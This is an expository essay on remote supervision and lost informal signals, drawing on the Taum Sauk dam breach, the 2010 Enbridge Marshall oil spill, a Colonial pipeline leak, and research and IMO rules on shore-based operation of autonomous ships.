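The estimate of the true level comes from *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), the report of FERC's independent panel of three engineers. The panel compared the reservoir sensors with a separate pressure gauge in the powerhouse, which could also show the reservoir level when the machines were idle. At 5:50 on the morning before the failure, the gauge read 1,595.9 feet and the sensors read 1,591.7, about 4.2 feet too low. Adding 4.2 to the sensors' final reading of 1,593.7 gives 1,597.9, but the panel thought the water had probably not risen above 1,597.7, because a backup probe at that height had not triggered.

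At 1,597.7 feet, the water would have been 0.7 feet above the lowest panel but only 0.2 to 0.3 feet above the two panels in the section that failed. Hendron and colleagues suggest that differences in the rockfill could explain why the wall broke where less water flowed over it.

In October, AmerenUE had lowered the automatic stop from 1,596 to 1,594 feet after discovering that the pipes had moved. Since the lowest panel was at 1,597 feet, the new limit could prevent an overflow only if the sensors read less than three feet too low. By the end they read about four feet too low. If the operator had left the last pump to stop automatically, it would not have stopped until the water reached about 1,598 feet.

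### Why the backup probes did not help

The plant also had two metal probes near the top of the wall, which completed an electrical circuit when water touched them. They did not depend on the pressure sensors. Tests after the failure showed that both still worked.

In November 2004 AmerenUE set the two high-water probes at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, and either one could stop the pumps. Within about two weeks, one had tripped a pump while the displayed level was only 1,595 feet. The next day, a consulting engineer added a sixty-second delay so that a passing wave would not trip the pumps. In February 2005 he changed the program so that both probes had to be wet to stop the pumps. When investigators asked why, he could only hypothesize that he had wanted the high-water probes to match the low-water ones. Somebody also raised the probes to 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet, but Hendron and colleagues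 could not find out when or why.

The wall had settled unevenly, so water would run over its lowest panel before touching either probe. The probes' new height looked reasonable where they were mounted, because the upper one was still four inches below the top of the wall there. AmerenUE had surveyed the lowest panel in the same month that it installed the probes.

On 14 December the water probably reached the lower probe but not the upper one, and the new logic required both, so the pump kept running. FERC calculated that if either probe alone could have stopped the pump, with a ten-second delay, the lower one would have done so and kept at least 3.6 inches of water from going over the wall. The section that failed was about as high as that probe, so this might have saved it, although the lowest panel would still have overflowed. The sixty-second delay mattered less than the probes' height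 or the new logic, because one pump raised the water by only about three-quarters of an inch a minute.

### Would someone on site have saved the dam?

In December, someone watching for water to come over the wall would have had very little time to act. One pump raised the reservoir by a foot in about 15 minutes, so only eight to ten minutes passed between the first spill at the lowest panel and the collapse. In September, Robbs saw an overflow that the remote display could not show, and he got the water lowered, but by Cooper's rough estimate about half an hour passed between the sighting and the start of the generators. In December, a watcher with a radio and the authority to stop the pump might have stopped it in time, if he had been looking at the right part of a wall more than a mile long, in the dark.

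A well-trained watcher could have recognized the danger before the reservoir spilled. The original design called for a gap of two feet between the water and the top of the wall. At the investigators' pumping rates, the water rose past that limit nearly half an hour before it spilled over the lowest panel. But RIZZO found that AmerenUE had not given the two-foot figure to the technicians who inspected the reservoir.

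People on site had already found most of the evidence. On 27 September, Cooper went up to the reservoir when the display showed the usual 1,596 feet and noticed wet patches on the outside of the wall. He drove over to them, climbed onto the vehicle and found the water four inches from the top of the wall. A fixed instrument could not have investigated the patches. A colleague then excluded from the average a sensor that disagreed with the others, and added 0.4 feet to the reading.

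According to newspaper reports that Rogers and Watkins cite, the plant's operator e-mailed his supervisors the same day. He called overflowing the reservoir an absolute "NO-NO" and warned that it would erode the dam until it failed. In early October, staff found the pipes bent and photographed them. They understood that the bend would make the readings too low.

AmerenUE responded by lowering the automatic stop, consulting a diver and designing a stronger mounting. It had all the materials by 23 November, but the diver might not be free until the new year, and managers postponed the repair until spring, when the reservoir was due to be low. Rogers and Watkins say that this avoided an extra shutdown. They also point out that deregulation had made it profitable to run the plant about 300 days a year instead of 100. RIZZO, which was working for AmerenUE, gives a less damning explanation. It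 says the company probably believed that the backup probes would stop the pumps if the sensors failed completely.

An e-mail of 7 October nearly exposed the problem with the probes. Its writer reasoned that if the water had been four inches below the top of the wall on 27 September, the lower probe, seven inches below the top, should have triggered. It had not because the wall was about a foot lower where Cooper had looked than beside the probes. The writer offered to lower the probes but thought their height prevented nuisance trips. Nobody lowered them, although that would have been far easier than repairing pipes under water.

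FERC did not hear about the overtopping or the loose pipes until after the dam had failed, so its dam-safety engineers had no chance to object. Inside AmerenUE, one superintendent was responsible for both running the plant and keeping the dam safe. The September visit gave the company almost three months' warning, far more than a night watchman could have given in December. The warning did not prevent the failure because those who received it thought a two-foot adjustment would hold until spring.

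### Site rounds and other safeguards

After October, staff compared the reservoir with a gauge by eye once a week and put check marks on an inspection sheet. A weekly check can correct a steady sensor error, but this error was changing faster than that. The gap between the reservoir sensors and the powerhouse gauge widened noticeably on 2 December and again on 13 December, the day before the failure.

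What staff could notice also depended on the time of day. On 13 December the generators started at 6:05 a.m. and had lowered the water about ten feet by the time staff came on duty shortly after 7:00. Anyone who then looked only for water near the top of the wall would have seen nothing wrong, but a worker who recorded the actual level and compared it with the display could still have found an error of about four feet.

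The remote operators had evidence of the fault as well. At 23:20 on 13 December, the displayed level dropped by 1.5 feet within a minute while both pumps were running. Over about twenty minutes it showed a net rise of little more than a foot, when it should have risen by about three. The control system recorded all this, but FERC found that it had no alarm for implausible rates of change. A display that compared the level with the water being pumped in could have exposed the faulty reading, which is one aim of ecological interface design. When Hendron and colleagues interviewed operators from Osage and St. Louis, all but one said they had never seen anything unusual on their graphs. The exception remembered the level display freezing once or twice.

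For any rebuilt reservoir, RIZZO recommended training in dam safety and a way to stop the pumps that would still work if the control computer failed. It also advised AmerenUE to consider assigning dam safety and daily operation to different people. Those measures would make a warning more likely to reach someone who would act on it, but other reservoirs depend less on anyone noticing a problem. Hendron and colleagues note that some pumped-storage plants have a spillway large enough to carry the pumps' full output. Cabin Creek, a Colorado reservoir of about the same age as Taum Sauk, also had no spillway, and its operators once overfilled it until water flowed over the top. It survived largely because its builders had used cleaner rock, compacted it well and made the outer slope gentler.

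## The Enbridge pipeline spill of 2010

In 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline burst in Michigan, and staff in the company's control room in Edmonton, Alberta, did not realise it for more than 17 hours. Their screens correctly showed that the pipeline had lost pressure, unlike the screens at Taum Sauk five years earlier, which showed a false water level. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates pipeline accidents in the United States, reconstructed those hours in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

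The pipeline, Line 6B, was 30 inches across and ran 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. It broke in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, and released about 843,444 gallons of crude oil, which spread into a creek and then the Kalamazoo River. Enbridge pumped 81% of that oil into the broken pipe the next morning while trying twice to restart the line. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms such as headaches and nausea. By October 2011, Enbridge put the cost of the clean-up at $767 million.

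### Seventeen hours

Enbridge had planned to stop Line 6B for ten hours from the evening of Sunday 25 July to suit its delivery schedule. At 5:55 p.m., Michigan time, the operator began turning off the pumps, one station after another. At 5:58, as he was shutting down the last station, at Marshall, the pipe broke 0.6 miles beyond it. The station shut itself down, and three alarms appeared on his screen almost at once. He sent his own stop command within the same few seconds, so he assumed the shutdown had caused the alarms.

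By 6:03 the leak detection software had also given him an alarm of the type that indicated the largest leaks. An analyst who interpreted that software for the control room attributed the alarm to "column separation", a gap in the oil inside the pipe. The alarm soon cleared, as these alarms did whenever the oil stopped flowing. Nobody discussed it again that shift, though the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

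The night shift took over between 8:00 and 8:30. Its Line 6B operator later said that nobody had told him about the alarms. He did know that the pumps at Niles, two stations before Marshall, would be out of use because of an inspection, and he expected a difficult start.

At 9:25 p.m., someone who had been driving near Marshall's airport called 911 about a very strong smell, "either natural gas or maybe crude oil or something". Firefighters searched the area, found no gas leak and left at 10:54. In the 14 hours after the first call, 911 received seven more calls about the smell.

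The night operator started the line at 4:04 a.m., and the leak alarms returned within ten minutes. The night analyst also diagnosed column separation. He and one of the two shift leads supervising the room told the operator to keep pumping until the gap filled. The operator started a larger pump, but the pressure did not recover. He told the operator who handled the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." At about 5:00 he was pumping in 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since he started the line. A shift lead told him to stop.

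At 6:35 the other shift lead phoned the supervisor on call, who thought it was either a leak or column separation. The analyst told them that the alarm was "false", and the supervisor advised them to try again. The second restart lasted from 7:20 to 7:52 and went no better. Just before going home, the night operator told the Sarnia operator, "Something about this feels wrong."

The operator who replaced him looked back through the recorded data, found the large pressure drop from the previous evening and told his shift lead. At 10:16 a shift lead phoned Enbridge's manager for the Chicago region to ask whether someone should walk the pipeline near Marshall. The manager did not think so. He said nobody had phoned, and "if it's a rupture someone's going to notice that, you know and smell it." He was happy for them to start the line a third time. At 11:17, before they had started it, a worker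 from the gas and electricity company Consumers Energy called to say that oil was getting into a creek. A minute later, Enbridge closed the valves on either side of the break.

### Telling a gap from a hole

Oil normally fills a pipeline completely. If the pressure falls too low somewhere in the line, some of the oil turns to vapour and the bubble splits the column of liquid in two. This usually happens on high ground, where the pressure is lowest, and it is common when operators stop or start a line, because oil drains towards lower ground and into tanks. Operators close the gap by raising the pressure, for example by pumping in more oil.

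Enbridge's leak detection software, the Material Balance System, calculated how much oil should be flowing through each section of the line and raised an alarm if the result differed enough from the flow meter readings. The calculation assumed that the pipe was full of liquid, so it became unreliable when there was a gap in the liquid. Whether oil is filling a gap or leaking through a hole, it does not reach the far end, and the pressure is low beyond the last working pump, so the alarms look the same.

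Comparing the oil pumped in with the oil delivered can distinguish a gap in the oil from a burst pipe, but only after some time. Once the pumps have filled a gap, the pressure rises and deliveries catch up, whereas a burst pipe can keep losing oil for as long as the pumps run. During the first restart, a shift lead estimated that filling the gap would take about 20 minutes, which would be 132,000 gallons at the rate the operator reported. The control room staff pumped for about an hour, and the pressure on the far side of Marshall never rose above 3 pounds per square inch. Over the two restarts, Enbridge pumped in about 683,000 gallons, enough to fill more than three and a half miles of empty pipe.

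Enbridge had a written rule that staff must treat the line as leaking if the oil going in exceeded the oil coming out by more than 10%, or if the pressure did not rise to match. But the rule was in the procedure for routine delivery checks. The list of warning signs that operators were supposed to use when alarms came in did not mention a difference in volume.

The staff could also have checked whether column separation was likely at Marshall. The land there is fairly flat and rises by no more than 100 feet before the next station. In the previous year, staff had attributed only three alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. The NTSB found that operators on both shifts accepted the analysts' diagnosis without first looking at the elevation profile, the pressure history or the old alarms.

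### How the control room kept to the wrong explanation

The Edmonton control room had many features that help colleagues keep track of each other's work. The NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012), an earlier factual report on the accident, describes 25 people on each shift. Operators sat back to back in pairs so they could help each other with technical problems, and large screens could show a problem on any line to everyone in the room.

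The wrong explanation came from the analysts, whose job Enbridge had created only in 2008. If the software showed vapour in the line, their procedure was to tell the shift lead that the software was unreliable and that the decision to start the line was the operator's. But the control room staff expected them to call each alarm "valid" or "false", so an analyst who meant that the software was unreliable called the alarm false, and his colleagues took this to mean that there was no leak. The night analyst said afterwards that it was the operator's job to check the pressures for a leak, but the operators treated the analyst's interpretation as conclusive, according to the NTSB's factual report. Nobody had ruled out a leak, though each side could assume that the other had.

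More senior staff did not correct this. Enbridge chose its shift leads largely for their ability to manage people, and did not regularly test their technical knowledge. The night operator, who had three and a half years' experience, assumed they knew at least as much as he did. The supervisor on call also deferred to the analyst, who became the team's leader although no one had appointed him. The NTSB compared this with a runway collision at Detroit in 1990. A captain who had just returned to flying after a long absence let his first officer navigate on the ground in poor visibility, and they strayed onto a runway that another aircraft was using to take off.

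At 6:03 p.m. column separation was a reasonable first guess. The night analyst estimated that it accounted for three of every five calls he received. Few of the staff had dealt with a real rupture, and most had seen leaks only in simulator exercises that did not include the leak detection alarms. Enbridge had never trained operators, analysts and shift leads together. But the guess was no longer reasonable by 5:00 the next morning, when the staff had pumped oil for an hour with almost no effect on the pressure.

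Enbridge had a rule to stop a wrong guess from lasting that long. In March 1991 one of its pipelines burst at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in Edmonton blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. Afterwards, Enbridge told operators to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. By 2010 the rule also covered suspected column separation.

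During the first restart, the night operator reported that his ten minutes were up. The operator he was paired with then told a shift lead about a draft procedure she had used earlier that year on a deliberately drained pipeline. The procedure let staff estimate how long the gap would take to fill and start counting the ten minutes only after that. This was the kind of help the paired seating was meant to encourage, and it gave the team a reason to keep pumping. Another operator told investigators that staff were used to exceeding ten minutes. The NTSB likened this to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* disaster, in which people at NASA broke technical requirements so often that it became normal.

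At least three people had doubts. The night operator had the authority to shut the line down, but he voiced his suspicions mainly to colleagues at his own level. The Sarnia operator, who could see Line 6B on his own display, was incredulous when he heard about the second restart. He said he had told the analyst and both shift leads that he was worried about a leak, but the analyst dismissed the idea and he was too busy to pursue it. The operator on Monday's day shift got furthest with his doubts because he could point to a specific pressure drop. These doubts were informal signals too, and in Edmonton they reached the right people but did not change the decision.

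### Why the smell never reached Edmonton

The people of Marshall noticed the oil within hours, but their warning became less accurate as it was passed on. The first caller to 911 mentioned both natural gas and crude oil, but the dispatcher told the firefighters to look for a smell of natural gas.

The firefighters searched around industrial buildings and gas facilities with a combustible gas indicator, which would probably not have detected the oil unless it was very close. A gas company technician looking for the source of the same smell found no gas leak either. The firefighters could smell something strong but did not know what crude oil smelled like. They did not search along the pipeline or call Enbridge. When more people called 911, dispatchers told them that the fire department had already investigated.

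The NTSB blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to discount the rest. The firefighters and dispatchers could smell the leak, which the controllers could not, but they also settled on a wrong explanation. They ruled out natural gas and took that to mean there was no leak.

Before the spill, Enbridge mailed safety brochures every year, but these did not show where its pipeline ran. In February 2010 it helped run a training session for emergency officials, which three firefighters from Marshall's two departments attended. In a 2009 survey, only 47% of emergency officials and 23% of people living near pipelines said they were very well informed about the pipelines in their community.

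The Chicago manager was right that people would smell a rupture. Enbridge counted calls to its emergency line as one of its ways to detect leaks. But a lack of calls was evidence against a rupture only if people who smelled oil knew to call Enbridge, and in Marshall they called 911. If the firefighters had traced the smell to the pipeline on Sunday evening, Enbridge would have had hours of warning before the first restart.

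### Was distance the cause?

There is a good case for blaming distance. Someone at Marshall with no access to the data could have smelled the oil, which would have been hard to reconcile with column separation. Enbridge had a maintenance shop in the town. After Consumers Energy called, an employee there took less than half an hour to confirm oil on the ground.

The controllers could have recognised the rupture without smelling the oil, from the zero pressure, repeated leak alarms and several hundred thousand missing gallons. The day operator became suspicious just by looking at the recorded data. The firefighters were close enough to smell the oil and still did not find it. The NTSB named poor control-room training and poor public education as failures that had allowed the release to continue, but did not name the control room's location.

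Distance probably made the mistake last longer, because it deprived the controllers of a signal that did not depend on the software they distrusted. A closer control room would not have solved this, since no room can be near all 293 miles of a pipeline. The controllers needed to send someone to look. Under the existing procedure for suspected column separation, the shift lead was to have field staff check for a leak if the gap had not closed within ten minutes. Nobody in Edmonton raised the idea of sending someone with the regional manager until 10:16 on Monday morning.

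### What the NTSB recommended

In its *Safety Recommendation* (2012), a letter to Enbridge, the NTSB asked the company to train its control room staff in teams twice a year, using the leak detection software as well as the ordinary displays. It also asked for leak detection that would remain accurate while a line was stopping or starting, or had a gap in its column of oil. The NTSB wanted the federal pipeline regulator to require team training across the industry, similar to the crew resource management courses that teach airline pilots to work together. It also wanted everyone who helped decide whether a line should run to pass the same kind of qualification as the operators.

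To make better use of warnings from the public, the board repeated an earlier recommendation that pipeline companies be required to tell local emergency services each pipeline's contents, size and pressure. It also asked the national associations for fire chiefs and for 911 services to urge their members to seek this information themselves.

Enbridge had already added technical specialists to the control room, installed more flow meters on Line 6B, introduced rules for documenting shift handovers, and barred supervisors from overriding approved procedures. It had also told analysts to say only whether an alarm was valid. This would prevent an analyst from proposing a cause and a remedy, as the night analyst had done, but colleagues could still take "not valid" to mean there was no leak.

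### The Colonial leak and who finds leaks

In a smaller leak in Centreville, Virginia, the fire service did suspect a pipeline. According to the NTSB's *Colonial Pipeline Company Petroleum Product Leak*, a restaurant employee called 911 at 12:03 p.m. on 21 September 2015 to report a smell of gasoline. Within about an hour and a half, firefighters had found flammable vapour in the storm drains, ruled out natural gas and a nearby gas station, and asked Colonial about its two buried pipelines.

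Colonial's control centre in Georgia reported normal pressures. Two inspectors walked the route without gas detectors, noticed nothing unusual and left at about 3:30. The fire service began to suspect that someone had dumped fuel illegally, but crews kept finding more of it and called Colonial again that evening. Colonial then shut down both lines as a precaution. It took until the morning of 23 September to dig down to a cracked dent that was dripping fuel. The company estimated that 4,000 gallons had escaped.

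Colonial's controllers saw no sign of the leak on their screens, whereas the staff in Edmonton saw signs of theirs and misread them. Control systems of this kind generally cannot detect a leak smaller than about 2% of the flow. On Colonial's line, that was 216 gallons a minute, so a leak just below the limit could release more than 300,000 gallons in a day without raising an alarm. Normal pressures were therefore very weak evidence that the line was sound.

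Colonial told the NTSB about four other leaks within a year that its control system could not detect. A landowner, aerial patrols or inspectors found them. An earlier study covered 13 liquid pipeline accidents that the NTSB had investigated between 1992 and 2004. In 10 of them, controllers were slow to recognise the leak. These figures can't be used to work out what share of all leaks the public finds, because the study covered only accidents that led to a federal investigation, and Colonial's list leaves out any leaks that its control system caught.

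## Ships monitored and steered from shore

Ships' crews have always worked on board, but companies and researchers are now trying to move that work ashore, using cargo ships and ferries that can steer themselves. Staff monitor or control the ships from a room on land, called a remote operations centre, and step in when the automation cannot cope. If crews move there, officers lose the view from the bridge windows and the movement of the deck, and engineers lose the noise and smell of the engine room.

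### What ship sense is for

Man, Lundh and Porathe (2021), in *Seeking Harmony in Shore-based Unmanned Ship Handling*, describe ship sense as a gut feeling that draws on several senses at once. Officers feel the ship heave, pitch and vibrate, see the pattern of the waves, and hear the wind, the engine and the waves slamming into the hull. They also learn how their ship responds. A fully loaded ship has more inertia than an empty one, so it takes longer to start turning and to stop.

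Officers use this feeling to decide how fast to go and how sharply to turn. If a ship passes close to the side of a channel, for instance, the water speeds up in the gap and its pressure drops, which pulls the ship towards the bank. An officer who feels this pull can slow down or adjust the turn. In rough weather, the ship's movements help the officer choose a safer angle to the waves. Man and colleagues build on research by J. Prison, also at Chalmers University of Technology, who used the word "harmony" for the balance between what a ship handler can do and what the conditions demand.

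In fog, an officer already relies mainly on radar and the electronic chart, and a satellite link can send both ashore. An officer who moves to an office ashore therefore loses less information in calm, foggy weather than in a storm.

Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, visited vehicle ferries and remote operations centres, mostly in the Nordic countries, and drew on input from 44 maritime professionals. Engineers said they relied on abnormal sounds and smells to detect developing faults before any alarm went off. This is their own account, and nobody counted how many faults they caught this way or missed.

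### The MUNIN shore control centre

MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), a three-year European Union project that began in 2012, designed a shore control centre for an unmanned 200-metre bulk carrier. The ship would cross the ocean by itself, avoiding other vessels and bad weather, and signal for help with any problem it couldn't solve.

Before testing a prototype, Man and colleagues asked ten students on a master mariner course what would change if they handled a ship from shore. The students had spent 9 to 33 months at sea, none as an officer. In a two-hour discussion, they said that the body reacts faster than the instruments and that feeling the ship move kept their stress down. They expected to receive more information ashore but to be worse at telling what mattered. One thought people would be less stressed there, and "maybe too relaxed". They wanted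 a joystick instead of a mouse, and they expected gyroscopes and other sensors to reproduce some of what they felt on board.

These are the students' opinions about a workplace they had not used. Man and colleagues also point out that the students might have seen unmanned ships as a threat to their careers, which could explain why the discussion drifted towards whether the idea was feasible.

The prototype trials provide some evidence of how people behaved. Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, recruited four master mariners and a ship's engineer. The five participants had spent an average of ten years at sea. Each operator supervised six simulated ships, with a dashboard for each. A dashboard had nine panels covering different aspects of the ship, each with a green, yellow or red flag. Yellow meant that something needed attention, and red that it was critical. The operator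 therefore had 54 flags to watch, as well as a sea chart, a weather chart and a display for steering. An operator who needed help had to ask a supervisor, who could call in a captain or an engineer.

After about two hours of preparation, the participants worked through five scenarios over two days. Two began with engine-room faults, one a failing injection pump and the other an overflow of water. In a third, a ship on a collision course did not follow the rules for giving way. In a fourth, the automatic rerouting failed during a storm. In the final scenario, the captain had to steer the ship through a channel and hand it over to a crew who would take it into port.

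Video showed one operator missing an alarm while busy with several tasks. In some scenarios the system gave no alarm when it should have, or gave one too late for the operator to respond comfortably. In the collision scenario, the operator tried to solve the problem alone and admitted afterwards, "I called the captain late." The captain then had to work out what was happening from the displays and the operator's explanation while the other ship approached.

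In interviews, participants asked for onboard cameras and sound from the ship. "Here we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines", one said. Another felt no urgency, although things were happening fast.

Only some of these problems come from losing ship sense. An operator may call the captain late because of overconfidence or because the rules do not say when to call, and that can happen on a bridge too. The researchers did not run the scenarios on a bridge for comparison or report scores for awareness or reaction time. Parts of the software were also unfinished. The trials show several ways shore supervision can go wrong, but not how much worse it is than working on board.

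Shore centres have a good reason not to copy a ship's alarm settings. If an alarm is set to sound when a ship rolls more than 20 degrees, an officer on board will have felt the rolling build up and may already have changed course. An operator ashore who has been dealing with another ship may know nothing about it until the alarm sounds. Man and colleagues therefore recommended that alarms ashore leave more time to react and show how a problem is developing, instead of only changing colour when a reading crosses a limit.

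### Sending the view, the sound and the motion ashore

Prometheus, a workstation from the Shore Control Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), is meant to restore several of the missing senses together. Gusev, Tufte and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2025, and *Situation awareness by design*, an article from the Norwegian industry group Ocean Autonomy Cluster, describes the work. The design started as a single screen in a van. After seven rounds of changes, it had become a cockpit with a panoramic display that wraps 225 degrees around the operator, extending slightly behind them on each side.

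A wide picture helps the operator judge the direction of other ships. If another ship stays in the same direction while it gets closer, the two are likely to collide. With a panorama, the operator can judge direction by turning their head, as on a bridge, whereas with separate camera pictures they have to remember which way each camera points.

Prometheus also has spatial audio, which makes sounds seem to come from particular directions, and haptic feedback, which conveys information through touch. The team tested it on an experimental ferry, milliAmpere1, using operators' feedback, usability tests and biometric measurements. People attending the conference also took part in evaluations. The article reports that the displays, sound, touch and controls "substantially improved" situation awareness and reduced mental effort, but it does not give the number of participants, their scores or what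 the researchers compared the workstation with. It also doesn't separate the effect of each feature, so a centre that could afford only the panorama would not know how much of the benefit to expect.

A microphone in an engine room could send ashore sounds that nobody had thought to set an alarm for, so it comes closer than a dashboard to preserving an informal signal. An operator with six ships, however, would have six engine rooms to listen to. NASA's controllers could follow four voice loops at once, but they were listening to people talking about different subjects. Six similar engines would probably be harder to tell apart, and an operator who listened to only one would miss a change in any of the other five.

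To restore the feeling of motion, a centre could use a moving seat or the vibrating hardware that Man and colleagues suggested. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, took a different approach in its new safety code for autonomous ships. According to the code's text in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a system on board should continuously measure the size and acceleration of the ship's movements. It should raise an alert if they pass a set limit, and suggest a new speed or course to suit the direction of the waves.

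This could replace ship sense fairly well for decisions that designers have foreseen, such as slowing down when the ship rolls too much, and it may even be more consistent than a tired officer. But it would not help with an unfamiliar shudder that stayed below the limit, which someone on board might investigate.

### Porathe's display for a sudden alarm

Thomas Porathe, who worked on MUNIN and later moved to NTNU, focused on what happens when an alarm calls an operator back to a ship they have not been following. In 2021 he proposed a "quickly getting into the loop" display that opens automatically with the alarm. He explains in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* that the display should help the operator understand the situation at a glance, show what the automation intends to do, and make it easy to choose a different action.

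*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) gives an example in which another ship is approaching from ahead on the left and should give way, but a collision is possible. A chime sounds and the display opens with an orange border, which marks a warning that does not require the operator to act. An icon shows the other ship from the angle at which someone on the bridge would see it. Red pie charts count down the time until the automation makes its own evasive turn.

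The display also shows the weather, because poor visibility changes which collision rules apply. A short text or a chart shows how the automation interprets the situation and where it predicts both ships will go. The operator can let the automation continue, click on an alternative route or, as a last resort, take over with a joystick.

In this design the automation always has a plan and carries it out if nobody replies. Porathe wanted to avoid what happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors and the automation suddenly handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their displays. The plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. He thought an officer already following a situation might be able to respond within seconds, while a remote operator busy with another ship would probably need minutes. He also proposed giving each operator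 a "readiness level", so that the automation could estimate how long a reply was likely to take.

The cruise ship *Viking Sky* shows why the operator also needs a way to overrule the automation. Early on 23 March 2019, the engine control room received 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the automation shut down the diesel generators to protect them, and the ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people on board. It drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground before the engineers restarted generators. Porathe, writing before the final accident report, thought the crew should have had a button to postpone the shutdown, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. The shutdown surprised the engineers even though they were on board with the machinery.

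The weakness of Porathe's display, as he acknowledges, is that it depends on the automation's diagnosis. If the automation misses a problem, the display never opens, and a wrong diagnosis makes the operator lose time reading about the wrong problem. In Enbridge's control room, an expert's confident but mistaken diagnosis kept the pumps running, and a clear display of a mistaken diagnosis could be just as persuasive. Live pictures beside the explanation would let the operator check it.

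Porathe suggested something similar for a lost connection. The centre would keep an up-to-date copy of the ship's decision-making software, known as a digital twin. If the link failed, the screen would show the twin's predictions of what the ship was doing instead of going blank. These would soon be out of date, though, and might not include a fishing boat that appeared after the link failed. The centre would have to mark them clearly as predictions so that nobody mistook them for a live picture.

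Both papers describe concepts and report no trials of the display. In the 2021 paper, Porathe says the pandemic had kept him from interviewing any users.

### Watching several ships at once

On a bridge, almost everything an officer sees and feels belongs to the same ship. A remote operator with several ships can remember a piece of information correctly but attach it to the wrong ship. Man and Persson call this the "carryover effect", a term they take from a 2020 paper by Fan and colleagues. For example, after dealing with a ferry whose battery is 80% full, an operator might switch to one with 30% left and plan its next crossing as though it also had 80%, even though every reading on the screens is correct.

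The experts and experienced mariners in the study consistently named this as a risk, but the study did not measure how often it happens. Switching between ships is demanding because each has its own route, traffic, battery level and alarms. At one remote operations centre, a workstation had up to 13 screens, which did not all work the same way. One ferry operator imagined that two navigators and an engineer could together supervise four to six ships. At another centre, a backup operator took over the rest of the fleet whenever a serious event on one ship occupied the main operator. Participants worried that this would not work with a larger fleet, where two ships could easily have trouble at the same time.

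Alarms add to the workload. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors. An engineer on board can walk to the battery room to check, while an operator ashore may have to ask the crew. At one operations centre, engineers already spent a lot of time working out with crews what was happening on board.

Porathe writes that MUNIN's researchers envisaged one operator having six ships on the open ocean, fewer in busy waters and probably one during mooring. He suggested mixing these tasks over a shift to keep the workload manageable. This might also help with boredom, which can be a problem even with several ships. Participants in Man and Persson's study expected operators' minds to wander during ferry crossings, which last 10 to 30 minutes on very predictable routes.

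### The case for working ashore

A shore operator does not get seasick or have to sleep on a ship rolling in a storm, can't be injured by an accident at sea, and can go home after a shift. Porathe describes modern seafaring as industrial work, with long, boring hours around the clock and very short stops in ports far from city centres. A bridge crew exhausted or made ill by bad weather may have plenty of ship sense but be unable to use it well.

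People ashore can also have information that a bridge crew lacks. By comparing ships on the same route, they might notice that one is using more energy than the others, which would be hard to tell from on board. Man and Persson, of the engineering company ABB, also expect shore centres to improve energy management and let specialists support several ships. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes sensors that could show the operator more than someone can see from a bridge, such as night-vision cameras and small drones that fly ahead of the ship.

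These benefits are plausible, but Man and Persson heard concerns that shore work involves long hours of sitting still and mental fatigue from scanning many screens. Neither they nor the MUNIN researchers compared fatigue, missed faults or reaction times between a crew on board and a team ashore.

Other research does not fill this gap. *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels* (2024) used a simulation to show that shore operators may make poorer decisions in complicated waters because they have too little situational awareness. That supports giving them better information, but it does not show that a bridge crew would have decided better. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, a literature review that looked for empirical studies on designing such work around people, drew on only eight publications from 2013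 to 2025.

The most useful experiment would have the same mariners handle the same voyages both aboard ship and from shore, in calm weather as well as storms.

### The IMO code and commercial ships in 2026

The IMO adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code is voluntary for now and applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). After countries have gained experience with it, the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032.

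Under the IMO code, a remote operations centre should have a separate certificate for each ship it operates, issued only after an inspection. It should also have a separate staffing document for each ship and, if it operates several, an approved plan for sharing out the watches. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the original safety assumptions. One human master must be responsible for each ship at all times. The master can work ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is.

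Remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to those that international rules require of seafarers. One of the students in the MUNIN discussion had suggested hiring computer engineers instead. Operators should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control, but the code does not specify the number of minutes or set a maximum number of ships per operator.

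Several provisions deal with problems seen in the MUNIN trials and the ferry study. A workstation that covers more than one ship should sort alerts by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. This could make carryover errors less likely, though it would not stop an operator from misremembering a battery level. Each situation should produce only one alert where practicable. The connection should survive any single failure, and operators should always be able to see its status. Man and Persson saw a centre lose its connection during one of their visits.

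The code's chapter on remote operations says that operators need sufficient and accurate data, but it does not mention engine sound, vibration or a panoramic view. The code is goal-based, so it describes the result and leaves much of the method to the designers and the authorities who approve the ship. It is more specific about fire, stating that every space with a fire risk should have a means of detecting fire and a separate means of confirming it. These would replace a crew member's sense of smell once there is a fire, but perhaps not earlier, when insulation is only beginning to overheat.

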